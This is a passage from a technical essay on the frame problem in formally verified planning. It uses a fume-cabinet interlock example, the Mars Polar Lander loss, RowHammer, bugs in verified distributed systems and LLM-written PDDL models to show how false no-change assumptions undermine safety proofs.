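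Isabelle has proved soundness for this f, so the final theorem for PDDL no longer needs it as a premise. The theorem's only assumption about the plan is that it runs in the model. The initial state is the one given in the problem file, whereas the general theorem allows any state that fits the initial world model.

| | General theorem | PDDL version |
|---|---|---|
| The function f | Any function that takes states to states | The model's own update |
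| Conditions (i) and (ii) | A premise | A consequence of how f is defined |
| Initial state | Any state that fits the initial world model | The one in the problem file |
| Real cabinet has a door switch, model omits it | Does not apply to the real open-door | Applies to the modelled open-door, with the fan still on afterwards |

Abdulaziz and Lammich present these theorems as sanity checks on their definitions, which is a legitimate use. Lifschitz's functions and the set operations of STRIPS are two ways of describing how a plan runs, and a proof that they agree makes a mistake in either less likely. The PDDL version also shows that the two descriptions still agree once types and action templates are added. But a reader could easily take a "soundness theorem" for PDDL to be a result about real actions. It would be one only if f described the real actions, and then (i) and (ii) would again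 need evidence.

### What the verified validator adds

Abdulaziz and Lammich used the same definitions to build what was, to their knowledge, the first formally verified plan validator. They defined a valid plan abstractly, wrote an efficient program, and proved that the program accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well-formed and the plan is valid by that definition. The definition tests only the goal and the preconditions, but one can check a safety property by adding it to the goal and to the precondition of every action. For the cabinet, the added condition is "the valve is closed or the fan is on", which the validator's fragment of PDDL can express.

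The work was worth doing because the existing validators had errors. VAL, the best-known one, is a C++ program with many optimisations. Patrik Haslum wrote another, INVAL, in Common Lisp and tried to keep it close to the definition of PDDL. Abdulaziz and Lammich found a fault in how VAL checks preconditions. If an action requires the atom (P OA OB), VAL also accepts a state that contains (P O AOB), which has the same letters in the same order but concerns different objects. They used this to construct invalid plans that VAL accepts. Such a fault could let a fact about one valve satisfy a requirement about another.

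VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans that contained an action without preconditions, and three of the cabinet's four actions have none. INVAL ran forever on some problems with circular type declarations. None of these errors had shown up on the problems from past planning competitions, although VAL crashed on 111 of those problems. The verified validator ran much faster than INVAL and about as fast as VAL.

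The proof does not cover the parser, which reads the problem file, or the command-line interface. Abdulaziz and Lammich also say that the correctness theorem helps only someone who believes the abstract definitions are right. Those definitions are short enough to read. By Abdulaziz and Lammich's rough count, applying an action takes three lines in Isabelle, compared with 23 in INVAL and 75 in VAL. Those three lines produce every no-change claim in every plan the validator checks.

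Verification ensures that the program copies unmentioned facts exactly as the definition requires, but it does not check whether a fact should have been copied. If the problem file omits the door switch, the verified validator will correctly report that the plan is valid, but the real valve will open without ventilation.

### Between the actions and outside the atoms

Lifschitz's conditions concern what each action does, and the theorem assumes more than that. It represents a plan by applying one function to the result of another. For the first two steps of the cabinet's plan, this gives:

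s₂ = f_open-door(f_start-fan(s₀))

The state that results from start-fan is also the state in which open-door begins. The notation cannot represent anything that happens between the two actions. The survey *Logic-based reasoning about actions and plans in AI* describes this as part of the classical framework, in which the world changes only when an action occurs. STRIPS and several later planners were built within that framework.

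Suppose the fan's motor overheats and cuts out ten minutes after starting, while nobody is touching the cabinet. Opening the door, loading the sample and opening the valve each leave the fan as it was. The description of every action can be sound, yet the valve can still open with the fan off. Schubert's action closure, the assumption that we know all the relevant actions that took place, would not exclude this case, because no action stopped the fan.

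The premise remains when the model includes clock times. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) describes a verified validator for plans whose actions take time and can overlap. Each action has effects at its start and end, and may have an *invariant*, a condition that must hold while it runs. In the paper's example, a passenger can enter a lift only if its door stays open throughout. In the model, the state changes only when an action starts or ends.

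Because the model assumes that nothing can change before the next action starts or ends, a validator can check an invariant over a whole stretch of time by testing it once between each pair of successive changes. An earlier definition of PDDL put this test exactly halfway between the two changes. Abdulaziz and Koller allow it at any moment in between, and prove that their more abstract definition of a valid plan, which has no such tests, accepts the same plans. If the cabinet's valve had to stay open for an hour with the fan running, and no other action started or ended in that hour, the validator would check the fan once.

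The lists of effects also determine which actions may happen at the same instant. Abdulaziz and Koller forbid this if one action changes a fact that the other requires, or if one adds a fact that the other deletes. With the door switch in the model, open-door deletes fan-on and start-fan adds it, so the two actions interfere. Without the switch, the lists have nothing in common, and a plan that starts the fan at the instant the door opens passes the check. A missing effect can therefore make the validator compute the wrong state and also permit combinations of actions that it should forbid.

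Another premise concerns what a state is. Lifschitz assumed that we can tell whether a state satisfies a formula, so a state could contain far more than the model's atoms. In the Isabelle version, a state is a *valuation*, a table that assigns true or false to each atom, and nothing else. The cabinet has four fluents, so it has sixteen possible states.

This restricts what f can describe, whether or not any no-change claim is true. A function gives one result for each input, so the same action must have the same outcome whenever the four fluents have the same values. Suppose the fan and the valve's motor share a worn fuse. Opening the valve leaves the fan running on Monday but blows the fuse on Tuesday, although both days start from the same row of the table. No function on the sixteen states describes this cabinet correctly. We can add a fluent for the fuse only if someone has thought of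 it.

### Proofs that no plan is unsafe

A safety proof for one plan depends only on the actions in that plan. A stronger proof shows that no sequence of actions can reach a bad state, so a planner may choose any plan. This proof must cover each available action in every state where it might occur.

For the cabinet as it stands, no such proof exists, because open-valve has no precondition and the one-step plan open-valve is already unsafe. Suppose we give it the precondition fan-on. It is then possible to prove that, in the four-action model, the valve is never open with the fan off. The property holds at the start, when the valve is closed, and the proof shows that each action preserves it:

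- start-fan turns the fan on, which is enough by itself;
- open-door must leave a running fan running and a closed valve closed;
- load-sample must do the same;
- open-valve requires the fan to be on beforehand, and must leave it on.

A proof about all plans takes five no-change claims, while the proof for the original plan takes three. The difference is small only because the model is small. Each further action that affects neither the fan nor the valve adds two claims, one that it leaves a running fan running and one that it leaves a closed valve closed. If the model had 100 actions and only start-fan and open-valve affected the fan or the valve, the proof about all plans would use 197 claims, while the proof for the original plan would still use three. An error in the description of a rarely used cleaning action cannot harm a plan that leaves the action out, but it can invalidate a proof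 about all plans.

Software for such proofs usually treats them as proofs of *unsolvability*, meaning that a problem has no plan. If we make the bad state the goal, proving the problem unsolvable proves that no plan reaches that state. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) describes a system that produces and checks such proofs for actions that take time. A valid plan is easy to check by running through its steps, but a *certificate* of unsolvability, the evidence that an independent program can check, may be exponentially long in the size of the problem.

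In one of their examples, a person in a dark cellar has three broken fuses to mend, one match, and only one free hand. The match burns for five seconds and each repair takes two, so there is time for only two repairs and no plan mends all three fuses. That conclusion relies on many no-change claims, including that mending one fuse leaves the others broken. If fitting a new fuse sometimes restored the contact in the next one, the problem could have a solution that the model excludes.

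The system translates the planning problem into a network of *timed automata*, abstract machines that move between a few locations and use clocks to measure time. Each action gets its own automaton, and a main automaton sets the initial values and tests the goal. A model checker then searches the network's possible behaviours for a run that reaches the goal. If there is none, it outputs a certificate, which a verified program checks.

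Wang and Abdulaziz proved in Isabelle that every valid plan corresponds to a run of the automata that reaches the goal, so if no run reaches it, there is no valid plan. Both their definition of planning and the automata contain the inertia default. In the definition, applying an action changes only the facts and numbers that its description lists. In the automata, a transition changes only the variables it assigns, and when time passes, only the clocks change. The proof shows that the translation preserves the planning model's behaviour, including any false claims that something stays unchanged, so the proof would hold equally well for a cabinet model that omits the door switch.

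They also list what a user of the system still has to trust: the parser, the program that turns action templates into concrete actions, Isabelle's kernel, its code generator, and the compiler together with the hardware and runtime. They leave out the model checker because the verified program checks its certificate. The list is a careful account of the software, but a safety claim about real equipment would have to add the no-change claims of every action in the model.

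The verified system is practical, but it leaves many problems unsettled. With limits of 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory per run, it proved 75 of 397 benchmark problems unsolvable. It ran out of time or memory on most of the others. In the same comparison, the unverified tools UPPAAL and nuXmv proved 66 and 146 problems unsolvable, respectively.

Their translation is deliberately inexact in one place. It tests numerical invariants only at the start and end of an action, so the automata can carry out some plans that the planning model forbids. This is acceptable in a proof of unsolvability, because extra behaviours can make the system miss a proof but cannot make it certify a false one. A missing effect can lead it to certify a false proof, because the model leaves out something the equipment can do, and a bad state that the cabinet can reach may be unreachable in the model.

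## How the assumption fails

Suppose again that the cabinet's door has a safety switch, or *interlock*, that cuts the fan's power, and that the person who wrote the planning model didn't know about it. Once the door opens, the fan stays off until somebody closes the door and restarts the fan. In the model, open-door still has only one effect, making door-open true.

The validator correctly accepts the four-step plan under the model's rules. In the laboratory, start-fan turns the fan on and open-door turns it off. Load-sample requires only an open door and open-valve has no precondition, so both still run with the fan off.

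| After | Fan in the model | Fan in the cabinet | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| start-fan | on | on | closed |
| open-door | on | off | closed |
| load-sample | on | off | closed |
| open-valve | on | off | open |

The model is wrong about the fan in three rows, but only its no-change claim about open-door is false. Loading the sample and opening the valve do leave the fan as it was, so those claims are true, but they carry forward a value that was already wrong. Someone who tested those two steps on the real cabinet would find nothing to correct.

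The run doesn't look like a failure either, because every step works and it ends with the sample in place and the valve open, which was the goal. Adding fan-on as a precondition of open-valve would not make the validator reject the plan, because the validator checks the model's copied state, where the fan is still on.

### Four kinds of failure

The interlock is one of several ways a real fan can stop while the modelled fan keeps running. These need different repairs, so it helps to distinguish them.

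The simplest failure is an omitted direct effect. Suppose there is no interlock, but the door has an electric opener, and a wiring mistake makes its button switch off the fan as well. Opening the door by hand does not stop the fan, so the modeller can repair this by adding fan-on to the delete list of one action, pressing the button.

With the interlock, the fan stops whenever the door is open, whatever opened it. Stopping the fan is therefore an indirect effect of every action that opens the door. Editing the delete list of open-door would fix the present plan but not plans that open the door through a different action, so the better repair is a domain rule of the kind that Lin's system compiles into effects.

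An *outside event* is a change that none of the plan's actions causes, such as the motor overheating or a colleague switching the fan off. Reviewing the action descriptions does not reveal such an event, and adding it to one of them as an effect would make the model worse.

Finally, an action can influence a fluent through a variable that the model lacks, such as the condition of the worn fuse shared by the fan and the valve's motor. The modeller has to add a fluent for the fuse and make the effect of open-valve depend on it. Until then, tests are hard to interpret, because a successful test may only mean that the fuse was in better condition that day.

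How we classify a failure depends on both the model and the equipment. If the model replaced open-door and load-sample with a single action, insert-sample, and had no fluent for the door, the same interlock would be an omitted direct effect of insert-sample. Likewise, a colleague operating the switch is an outside event only if the model leaves the colleague out.

### Mars Polar Lander

Engineering has well-documented cases of false claims of no change, although the ones below did not involve verified plans. One is the loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999 and made no contact after its descent. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives premature shutdown of the descent engines as the most probable cause.

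Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that detected contact with the ground. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and counted two successive positive readings from one leg as a touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of a real touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But the legs unfolded much earlier, at a height of about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. According to JPL, this movement could make a sensor give a brief false signal. In tests, the signal's average length ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to cover two readings.

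The software stored the result in a variable. When the legs had finished unfolding, the sensor correctly went back to reporting no contact, but no line of code set the variable back to false. At 40 metres above the surface, the software checked the sensors before starting to use them. It would have ignored as faulty any sensor that reported contact at that height. The sensor now read correctly and passed the check, but the variable still recorded a touchdown, so the program switched the engines off. The lander would then have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, compared with a planned 2.4.

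The failure involved two claims of no change. The first, that unfolding the legs does not affect the touchdown signal, was false. The second was built into the program, because a variable keeps its value until an instruction changes it. This was true of the variable but not of the contact with the ground that it was supposed to represent. McCarthy's two axioms for STRIPS make the same distinction between a record and what it represents. The axiom about what is in the database held, but the axiom that whatever is in the database also holds in the world did not. For the next lander in the series, the programmers added one line that resets the variable before each new comparison of readings.

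The engineers knew that the sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but this effect was missing from the software's requirements. They had written a system requirement that the software must not use the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, partly to protect against such signals. That requirement did not mention the signals, however, and whoever copied the system requirements into the software specification left out that sentence. As a result, nobody tested for the false signals. A few weeks before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior specialists listed a false touchdown signal among the possible failures, but the contractor's account of the design and testing satisfied them. Asking experts whether a planning model is missing any effects may therefore not be enough, because someone also has to put what they know in the document that the validator reads.

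The lander sent no data during its descent, so this account is a reconstruction, based mainly on tests of the legs. In two trials with the next lander, at temperatures like those on Mars, all three legs unfolded, and each time at least one gave a signal long enough to stop the engines early. The board wrote that it could not positively rule out other causes, though it had little doubt about this one. No planner chose the sequence of steps, and nobody had proved it safe. The case supports only the conclusion that an unlisted effect of a routine action can get past several competent reviews and do its damage much later, at a step that is itself correct.

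### Memory that changes without being written to

Almost every program assumes that reading or writing the data at one memory address leaves the data at all other addresses unchanged. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) describe this isolation as a key property of a reliable and secure computer, and they show that commercial DRAM chips violate it. DRAM, the usual main memory of a computer, stores bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. As manufacturers made the cells smaller and packed them more tightly, it became harder to keep them from affecting each other electrically. Opening and closing one row many times can change bits in the rows next to it.

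*RowHammer* (2016), a later summary of this research, reports errors in 110 of 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014. The oldest affected module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was affected.

In this kind of failure, one of four, the influence passes through a variable that the model lacks. A programmer's model of memory contains addresses and values but not the charge in a cell or the distance between two rows, so it can't represent when an access to one address will disturb another. Two machines can therefore behave differently when they run the same program on the same data.

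Results on graphics processors vary with the hardware. *GPUHammer* (2025) tested three Nvidia models and found eight changed bits on one of them, the A6000, with at least one in every section of memory tested. It found none on the A100 or the RTX 3080, although the RTX 3080 uses the same type of memory as the A6000. These negative results cover only the access patterns the researchers tried, so they don't establish that the assumption holds for those two models.

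The countermeasures' more important weakness for planning is that they still depend on a complete list of affected rows. One common protection detects heavy use of a row and refreshes the rows around it before their charge leaks away. This replaces the assumption that no other row changes with the weaker assumption that only a few neighbours can. Industrial designs treat up to four rows on each side as neighbours. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) describes a different kind of disturbance, which travels along the chip's columns and changed bits in as many as 3,072 rows. The engineers who designed the protection had corrected for one missing effect, but their list of affected rows was again incomplete. A modeller who adds the interlock to the cabinet's model is in the same position, because the corrected model still depends on having a complete list of the things that stop the fan.

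These measurements are stronger evidence than the lander case because the researchers could repeat them and see the changed bits. The tests were designed to provoke memory errors, so they don't measure how often errors occur in normal use. They also didn't test any plan or proof. But they show that a no-change claim on which nearly all software relies can be false for years in most of the equipment on sale.

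### Bugs at the edge of a proof

Software that has been proved correct is a closer parallel to verified planning. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found sixteen bugs. All three are *distributed systems*, programs that run on several computers and keep their data consistent by exchanging messages, and all three had machine-checked proofs.

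None of the sixteen bugs was in the verified protocols, though the researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the study. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The bugs arose because the verified part relied on false assumptions.

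One of Chapar's bugs is a false no-change assumption. Chapar stores values under named keys and sends every change to the other servers. In the test, a client writes "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". A second client sees the request and writes "Reply" under another key. The network then delivers the "NA" message a second time, and the receiving server applies it again, which returns the first key to its old value. A third client now finds a reply but no request, the kind of inconsistency Chapar is supposed to prevent.

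No client wrote to the first key between the request and when it disappeared. To someone reasoning about the clients' actions, the repeated message is an outside event. Chapar implements a published algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but Chapar's servers used UDP, a network protocol that can lose messages or deliver them twice.

Other bugs on the list have little to do with inertia. Verdi's server crashed because its programmers expected one call to the operating system to return a whole client request, when it may return only part of one. Two bugs in IronFleet's tools could make the verifier accept incorrect programs, which is more like the fault in VAL than an omitted interlock. So the study is evidence about unverified assumptions in general, and only a few of its cases concern unexpected change.

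The findings also partly support verification. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, but many among the known bugs in mature systems without proofs. The sixteen bugs in the verified systems were concentrated in interface code, which was typically only a few hundred lines long, and testing tools the researchers built detect thirteen of them. They caution against generalising from three research prototypes, and note that because they concentrated on source code and specifications, bugs elsewhere may be underrepresented.

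I expect a planning model to be harder to check than a shim interface. A tester can read a few hundred lines of shim code, but a large planning model has thousands of action-fluent pairs, and for most of them nobody wrote down the claim that connects the model to the equipment.

### Planning models written by language models

Researchers have begun to use large language models to write planning models from descriptions in ordinary language. This might make missing effects less common, since language models are trained on many descriptions of things like doors and fans, or it might make them more common. The studies so far measure how closely a machine-written planning model matches one written by a person, which is related to how many effects it omits but is not a direct measure of it.

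The broadest comparison is by Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*. They collected 1,801 PDDL files from public repositories and planning competitions and narrowed these to 103 planning domains, using two as examples and 101 as tests. For each domain, people wrote a description that named the fluents and said in general terms what each action was for, but deliberately left out the action's preconditions and effects. A language model had to work these out and write the PDDL. The researchers then compared the effects the model wrote with those in the original file.

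The researchers scored the systems by *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of the listed effects that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct effects that are listed). The best system, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60 per cent on both preconditions and effects when it had no chance to correct its answer. The researchers went through errors by hand and found that most came from leaving out essential preconditions or effects.

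An F1 score reflects both missing and spurious effects, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean that 40 per cent of the effects were missing. Suppose the original action has four effects. A model that lists only two of them has perfect precision and a recall of one half, which gives an F1 score of 67 per cent. A model that lists all four along with four wrong ones has perfect recall and a precision of one half, which gives the same score. Only the first model has missing effects, which are usually the more dangerous error for a safety proof. A spurious effect can also mislead, for example by turning the fan on in the model when the real action does not.

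Hu and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the errors. Its judgements hardly agreed with those of human reviewers (Cohen's kappa was 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). The systems in this study date from early 2025 or before, so neither figure is a good guide to current systems.

In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) asked newer language models with public weights to repair twelve planning-competition domains. Earlier researchers had damaged these domains by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. GPT-4o, included as an older comparison, reached an F1 score of 0.38. The best newer model, GLM 5.2, reached 0.87 with a recall of 0.83, so on average it recovered about five in six of the original corrections.

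Each domain also had test plans, some that should work and some that should fail at a particular step. GLM 5.2's corrected models gave the right result on 82 per cent of these tests on average, but on only 6 per cent in one domain, Thoughtful. Seeing the test plans helped somewhat, and the best average with them was 92 per cent.

I think the comparison program in this study produced the more important result for safety. It searches, without using a language model, for the smallest set of corrections that makes every test plan come out right, so it passes all the tests by construction. Yet on average it recovered only 41 per cent of the true corrections. A planning model can therefore give the right answer on every test plan and still have many of its preconditions and effects wrong, because the tests constrain only the parts of the model they exercise.

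The language models did better by using the names of actions and fluents. If an action called pick-up doesn't change whether the robot is holding anything, its name shows that an effect is missing. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher excluded one domain because its author had deliberately chosen misleading names. The interlock would be a hard case for this approach, since nothing in the names open-door and fan-on suggests that one affects the other. A language model may have learned that some cabinets have interlocks, but the PDDL file doesn't show whether this one does. The scores probably overstate how well such systems would find effects that depend on the wiring of a particular machine.

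*Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) comes closer to actual use. A language model explores a simulated household called ALFWorld, writes a planning model as it goes, and revises it when a plan fails. The researchers examined 27 errors by hand, all from failed trials with OpenAI's o3-mini. The largest group was in the problem file, which lists the objects and initial facts. Errors in the action descriptions were usually missing or wrong preconditions or effects. The researchers note that such faults also occur in successful trials, where nothing exposes them. The cabinet's plan would likewise count as a success, since it puts the sample in place and opens the valve.

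None of these studies measures how often real effects are left out. Two compare the machine's model with a reference file that a person wrote, and the other uses a simulator. If that person forgot the interlock, a language model that also omits it gets full marks, and one that includes it loses points for a spurious effect.

### Models learned from data

A program can also learn a planning model from recordings of people or robots acting, but the recordings may not reveal an interlock. If the laboratory's staff have always opened the door before starting the fan, no recording shows the door being opened while the fan is running. The data then fit a cabinet with an interlock and one without equally well. A program that lists only the effects it has observed will give open-door no effect on the fan, although learning methods with a safety guarantee treat such gaps more cautiously.

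In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise define a side effect as any change in the real world that a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly ask for. They argue that in the past the same people usually wrote the model and the goal together, and so had to think about the situation, whereas someone who gives a goal to a learned model may not know what the model contains. They list six situations in which such a person might leave something important out of the goal. Most concern what the person knows or expects, but two are directly about defects in the model.

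In one kind of failure, the model cannot represent the side effect. Suppose that opening the cabinet lets fumes from an earlier sample into the room. The model has no fluent for the air in the room, so nobody can include clean air in the goal or write a safety property about it. This is worse than the worn fuse, which is a hidden cause, but one whose result, a stopped fan, the model can at least represent. The harm from the fumes is itself outside the model, so the proof doesn't mention it and therefore cannot be wrong about it.

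In the other situation, the model has the vocabulary to describe the side effect but represents it as impossible, so people may not bother to exclude it. Klassen and colleagues add that excluding it might not help, because a plan that avoids the side effect in the model could still cause it in reality. In the interlock example, somebody wrote the safety property for the cabinet and the validator checked it, but the real valve still opened without ventilation.

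Learned models may have an advantage too. A person building a model for one task tends to include only the facts that task requires, while a general-purpose learned model might have a very large set of fluents. A planner could then account for changes its user never thought of, for example by choosing the plan that changes the fewest fluents. But it can count only the changes that the model predicts. The cabinet's model predicts one change when the door is opened, but in the laboratory there are two. Klassen and colleagues therefore urge researchers to learn more of an action's effects than one task requires. Theirs is a position paper, so it gives reasons for concern but doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs.

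### Why planners can favour plans with missing effects

A planner searches among many plans and rejects those that are unsafe in the model. Errors in the model therefore affect which plans it keeps, and a plan it keeps can be more likely than one picked at random to have an effect that the model omits, which makes a no-change claim false.

Suppose there are 100 candidate plans for loading a sample, ten for each of ten loading procedures. Five of the procedures stop the fan, which makes the plans that use them unsafe. The model lists stopping the fan as an effect of four of these procedures but omits it for the fifth.

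| | Before the planner's check | After the planner's check |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plans | 50 | 50 |
| Unsafe plans whose hazard is in the model | 40 | 0 |
| Unsafe plans whose hazard is missing | 10 | 10 |
| Share with the missing hazard | 10% | 17% |

The check is worth doing because it lowers the share of unsafe plans from 50 to 17 per cent. But the share with the missing hazard rises from 10 to 17 per cent, because the planner removes 40 plans and none of them has that hazard. The model cannot identify any of the unsafe plans that remain. Testing random candidates in the laboratory would give an estimate of 10 per cent for the missing hazard, which is too low for the plans that the planner returns.

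The increase depends on how the two sorts of hazard are related. In the example, each plan uses one procedure, so a plan with the missing hazard never has a listed one. If the hazards were instead independent and 40 per cent of plans had a listed one, the planner would reject four of the ten plans with the missing hazard and 36 of the other 90. Six of the remaining 60 plans would have the missing hazard, which is still 10 per cent. If careless plans tend to have both sorts of hazard, rejecting those with a listed hazard also lowers the share with the missing one.

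The effect is stronger when the planner also prefers short or cheap plans, because precautions cost something. Give the cabinet's model a fifth action, close-door, and consider plans that use each action at most once. If the model omits the interlock, sixteen such plans reach the goal and satisfy the safety property in the model. Six of them have four steps and ten have five. In the real cabinet only one of the sixteen is safe:

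open-door, load-sample, close-door, start-fan, open-valve

With the interlock in the model, only one of the sixteen candidate plans passes the check. That plan has five steps, including closing the door. In a model without the interlock, closing the door is a wasted step, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will never return the safe one. Even picking one of the sixteen at random would give a one-in-sixteen chance of a safe plan.

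Searching more candidate plans can make a planner more likely to choose one that depends on an error in its model. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred relies on the model's omission of an effect, and that such plans always score better than the rest. If a planner examines ten candidates at random and takes the best-scoring one, the chance that it picks one of these is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. If it examines 500, the chance is over 99 per cent, even though the planner has no information that the model is wrong.

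These numbers are illustrative, and the effect is weak under some ordinary conditions. If the hazards listed in the model rule out only a few candidate plans, the proportions hardly change. In the table's example, rejecting five plans instead of 40 would raise the share with the missing hazard from 10 to 10.5 per cent. The effect is also weak if nearly every plan uses the same actions, or if the hazard's absence from the model gives a plan no advantage in length or cost. It is absent when a validator checks a fixed laboratory procedure once, because nobody has selected the procedure by its results in the model. It can return if the procedure's owner responds to a rejection by changing the steps until the validator accepts them.

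## Writing the assumption down

An electrician who reads the STRIPS version of the cabinet's model won't find the claim that opening the door leaves the fan running. Programmers had the same problem when they began to specify procedures by their results, and they have tried several ways of writing the missing claims down.

### "And nothing else changes"

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*, studied specifications of procedures, each made up of a precondition and a postcondition, which must hold after the procedure has run. One of their examples enrols a student in a course. In a pared-down version, Enrolled(st, crs) means that student st takes course crs, size(crs) is the number of students in the course, and a prime marks a value after the procedure has run:

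precondition: size(crs) < limit

postcondition: Enrolled′(st, crs) ∧ size′(crs) = size(crs) + 1

Suppose the database also has a predicate Prereq(c, d), meaning that course c is a prerequisite of course d, and an invariant that no course is its own prerequisite. Enrolment has nothing to do with prerequisites, so the procedure ought to preserve the invariant. With ∀c for "for every c", the proof has to make this step:

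from ∀c ¬Prereq(c, c), conclude ∀c ¬Prereq′(c, c)

The step does not follow because neither the precondition nor the postcondition contains Prereq′. So a procedure could enrol the student, make algebra a prerequisite of itself, and still meet the specification as written.

This is the loose reading of a specification, which allows any result that satisfies the postcondition. The tight reading adds "and nothing else changes". For prerequisites, the addition is the formula

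∀c ∀d (Prereq′(c, d) ↔ Prereq(c, d))

and the invariant now follows at once. Predicates that the postcondition does mention need more care. Enrolled has to change for one student and one course and stay the same for all others:

Enrolled′(x, y) ↔ Enrolled(x, y) ∨ (x = st ∧ y = crs)

This has the form of a successor-state axiom. Borgida and his co-authors took the idea from work on explanation closure in artificial intelligence.

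The description of open-door can be read to mean only that the door is open afterwards. That is true of a cabinet with an interlock, but it doesn't settle whether the fan is running, so nobody could use it to prove the plan safe. If the description also means that nothing else changes, it is false of that cabinet, because opening the door triggers the interlock.

The tight reading can also contradict other parts of a specification. In *Extracting Frame Conditions from Operation Contracts*, Niemann, Hilken and colleagues describe a smartphone model in which one operation moves all read messages to the trash. Its postcondition specifies what the trash contains afterwards, but not that the messages leave the inbox. An invariant forbids a message from being in both places, so the inbox must also change, which contradicts the assumption that nothing else changes.

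The cabinet would have the same conflict if its modeller wrote down the invariant that an open door means a stopped fan, but still read open-door tightly. With the fan running, no next state would satisfy both. Anyone who notices the conflict can find the false claim. Otherwise, a theorem prover can derive anything from the contradiction, including that the plan is safe. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) gives an extreme case in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A method's precondition contradicts itself, so the verifier accepts the postcondition that 2 equals 3.

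### What an omission means in each notation

With ordinary preconditions and postconditions, and in the specification languages TLA+ and Alloy, a fluent that the description doesn't mention may take any value, which is the opposite of the convention in STRIPS and PDDL. In the smartphone model, the operation for playing the next song specifies only the new song number and the file on the speaker. Niemann and colleagues point out that the phone could then also end up with a different speaker at a different volume, a longer list of songs and less credit for calls.

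The modeller therefore has to assert each absence of change. In TLA+, the effect of open-door is:

door-open′ = TRUE ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨fan-on, sample-in, valve-open⟩

The older notation Z has a symbol, Ξ, which asserts that a group of variables keeps its values. These assertions make descriptions long, and a modeller who adds a fluent has to revisit every action. Forgetting an assertion is fairly harmless for safety. If fan-on is missing from the list of unchanged fluents, the proof fails because the fan may be on or off after the door opens. Wrongly listing fan-on out of habit is more dangerous, but the false claim is at least written down where the electrician can strike it out.

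Combining specifications causes another problem when one team describes the door and another the fan. If the door description includes the condition that the fan is unchanged, it contradicts any description in which the fan starts at the same moment. If it doesn't mention the fan, it allows opening the door to have any effect on the fan, and somebody has to add the missing conditions once the two descriptions are combined. In STRIPS, the teams can merge their files without adding these conditions. The merged model then implies that no door action affects the fan, although neither team has considered whether that is true.

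A third convention is to list what an operation *may* change. VDM uses the keyword wr to mark the variables an operation may write, and Larch and Dafny have modifies clauses. Everything off the list keeps its value. The list permits changes but doesn't specify them, so a modeller who puts the fan on open-door's list without specifying the result leaves the fan's state undetermined. Such lists are short, but Niemann and colleagues report that they can permit too much when an operation has conditions or alternatives, because something that changes in one case may then change in all of them. Some languages let the modeller attach conditions to the list.

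A correct list of what may change can still mislead if two names refer to the same thing. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) discusses a C function that adds two numbers from an array and stores the sum at a location chosen by the caller. Under its specification, the function assigns only to that location, and a verifier proves this. Suppose the array contains 3 and 5, and the caller chooses the second element as the location. The function first copies the 3 over the 5 and then adds the two elements, which gives 6 instead of 8. It changed only the permitted location, but that location was part of its input. The remedy is to add a precondition that the two areas of memory don't overlap. A planning model with separate fluents for "the fan is on" and "air is flowing" has a similar weakness, because if the action that stops the fan lists only the first fluent, the second stays true.

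Language models often leave such conditions out. Zhou and colleagues developed a method that extracts the possible writes and overlaps from the code, then has a language model complete the specification. On 84 functions from real systems, it produced error-free frame specifications for 92.9 per cent. This was a relative improvement of 179 per cent over the best earlier method, which therefore succeeded on about a third. The method works because it can analyse the function's code. The corresponding evidence for the cabinet's door is in the wiring, which a program cannot read from the PDDL file.

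Action languages offer a fourth arrangement, in which the modeller declares inertia fluent by fluent. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2001) does this in K, a language where a fluent can be true, false or unknown. The declaration "inertial fan-on" amounts to Reiter's frame default for that one fluent. Without the declaration, the fan's state becomes unknown after any action that doesn't set it. C+, a related language, also has inertia declarations.

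K also allows conditions on a declaration. With a minus sign for "not", the modeller of a cabinet with an interlock could write:

inertial fan-on if −door-open

The fan now stays on by default only while the door is known to be closed. After open-door, the rule no longer applies, the fan's state is unknown, and the proof stops there. The modeller needs only to suspect that an open door matters, not to know what it does to the fan. This takes one declaration for each fluent, or two if false values should persist as well. However, an unconditional declaration still covers every action, so a modeller who routinely declares all fluents inertial restores the STRIPS convention.

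| Notation | A fluent that the action doesn't mention | If nobody thinks about the door and the fan |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS, PDDL | Keeps its value | The proof succeeds wrongly |
| Plain postconditions, TLA+, Alloy | May take any value | The proof fails |
| VDM, Larch, Dafny | Keeps its value unless it is on the list of what may change | The proof succeeds wrongly, unless a verifier can compare the list with code |
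| K | Keeps its value if declared inertial | The proof succeeds wrongly if fan-on is declared inertial without conditions, and otherwise fails |

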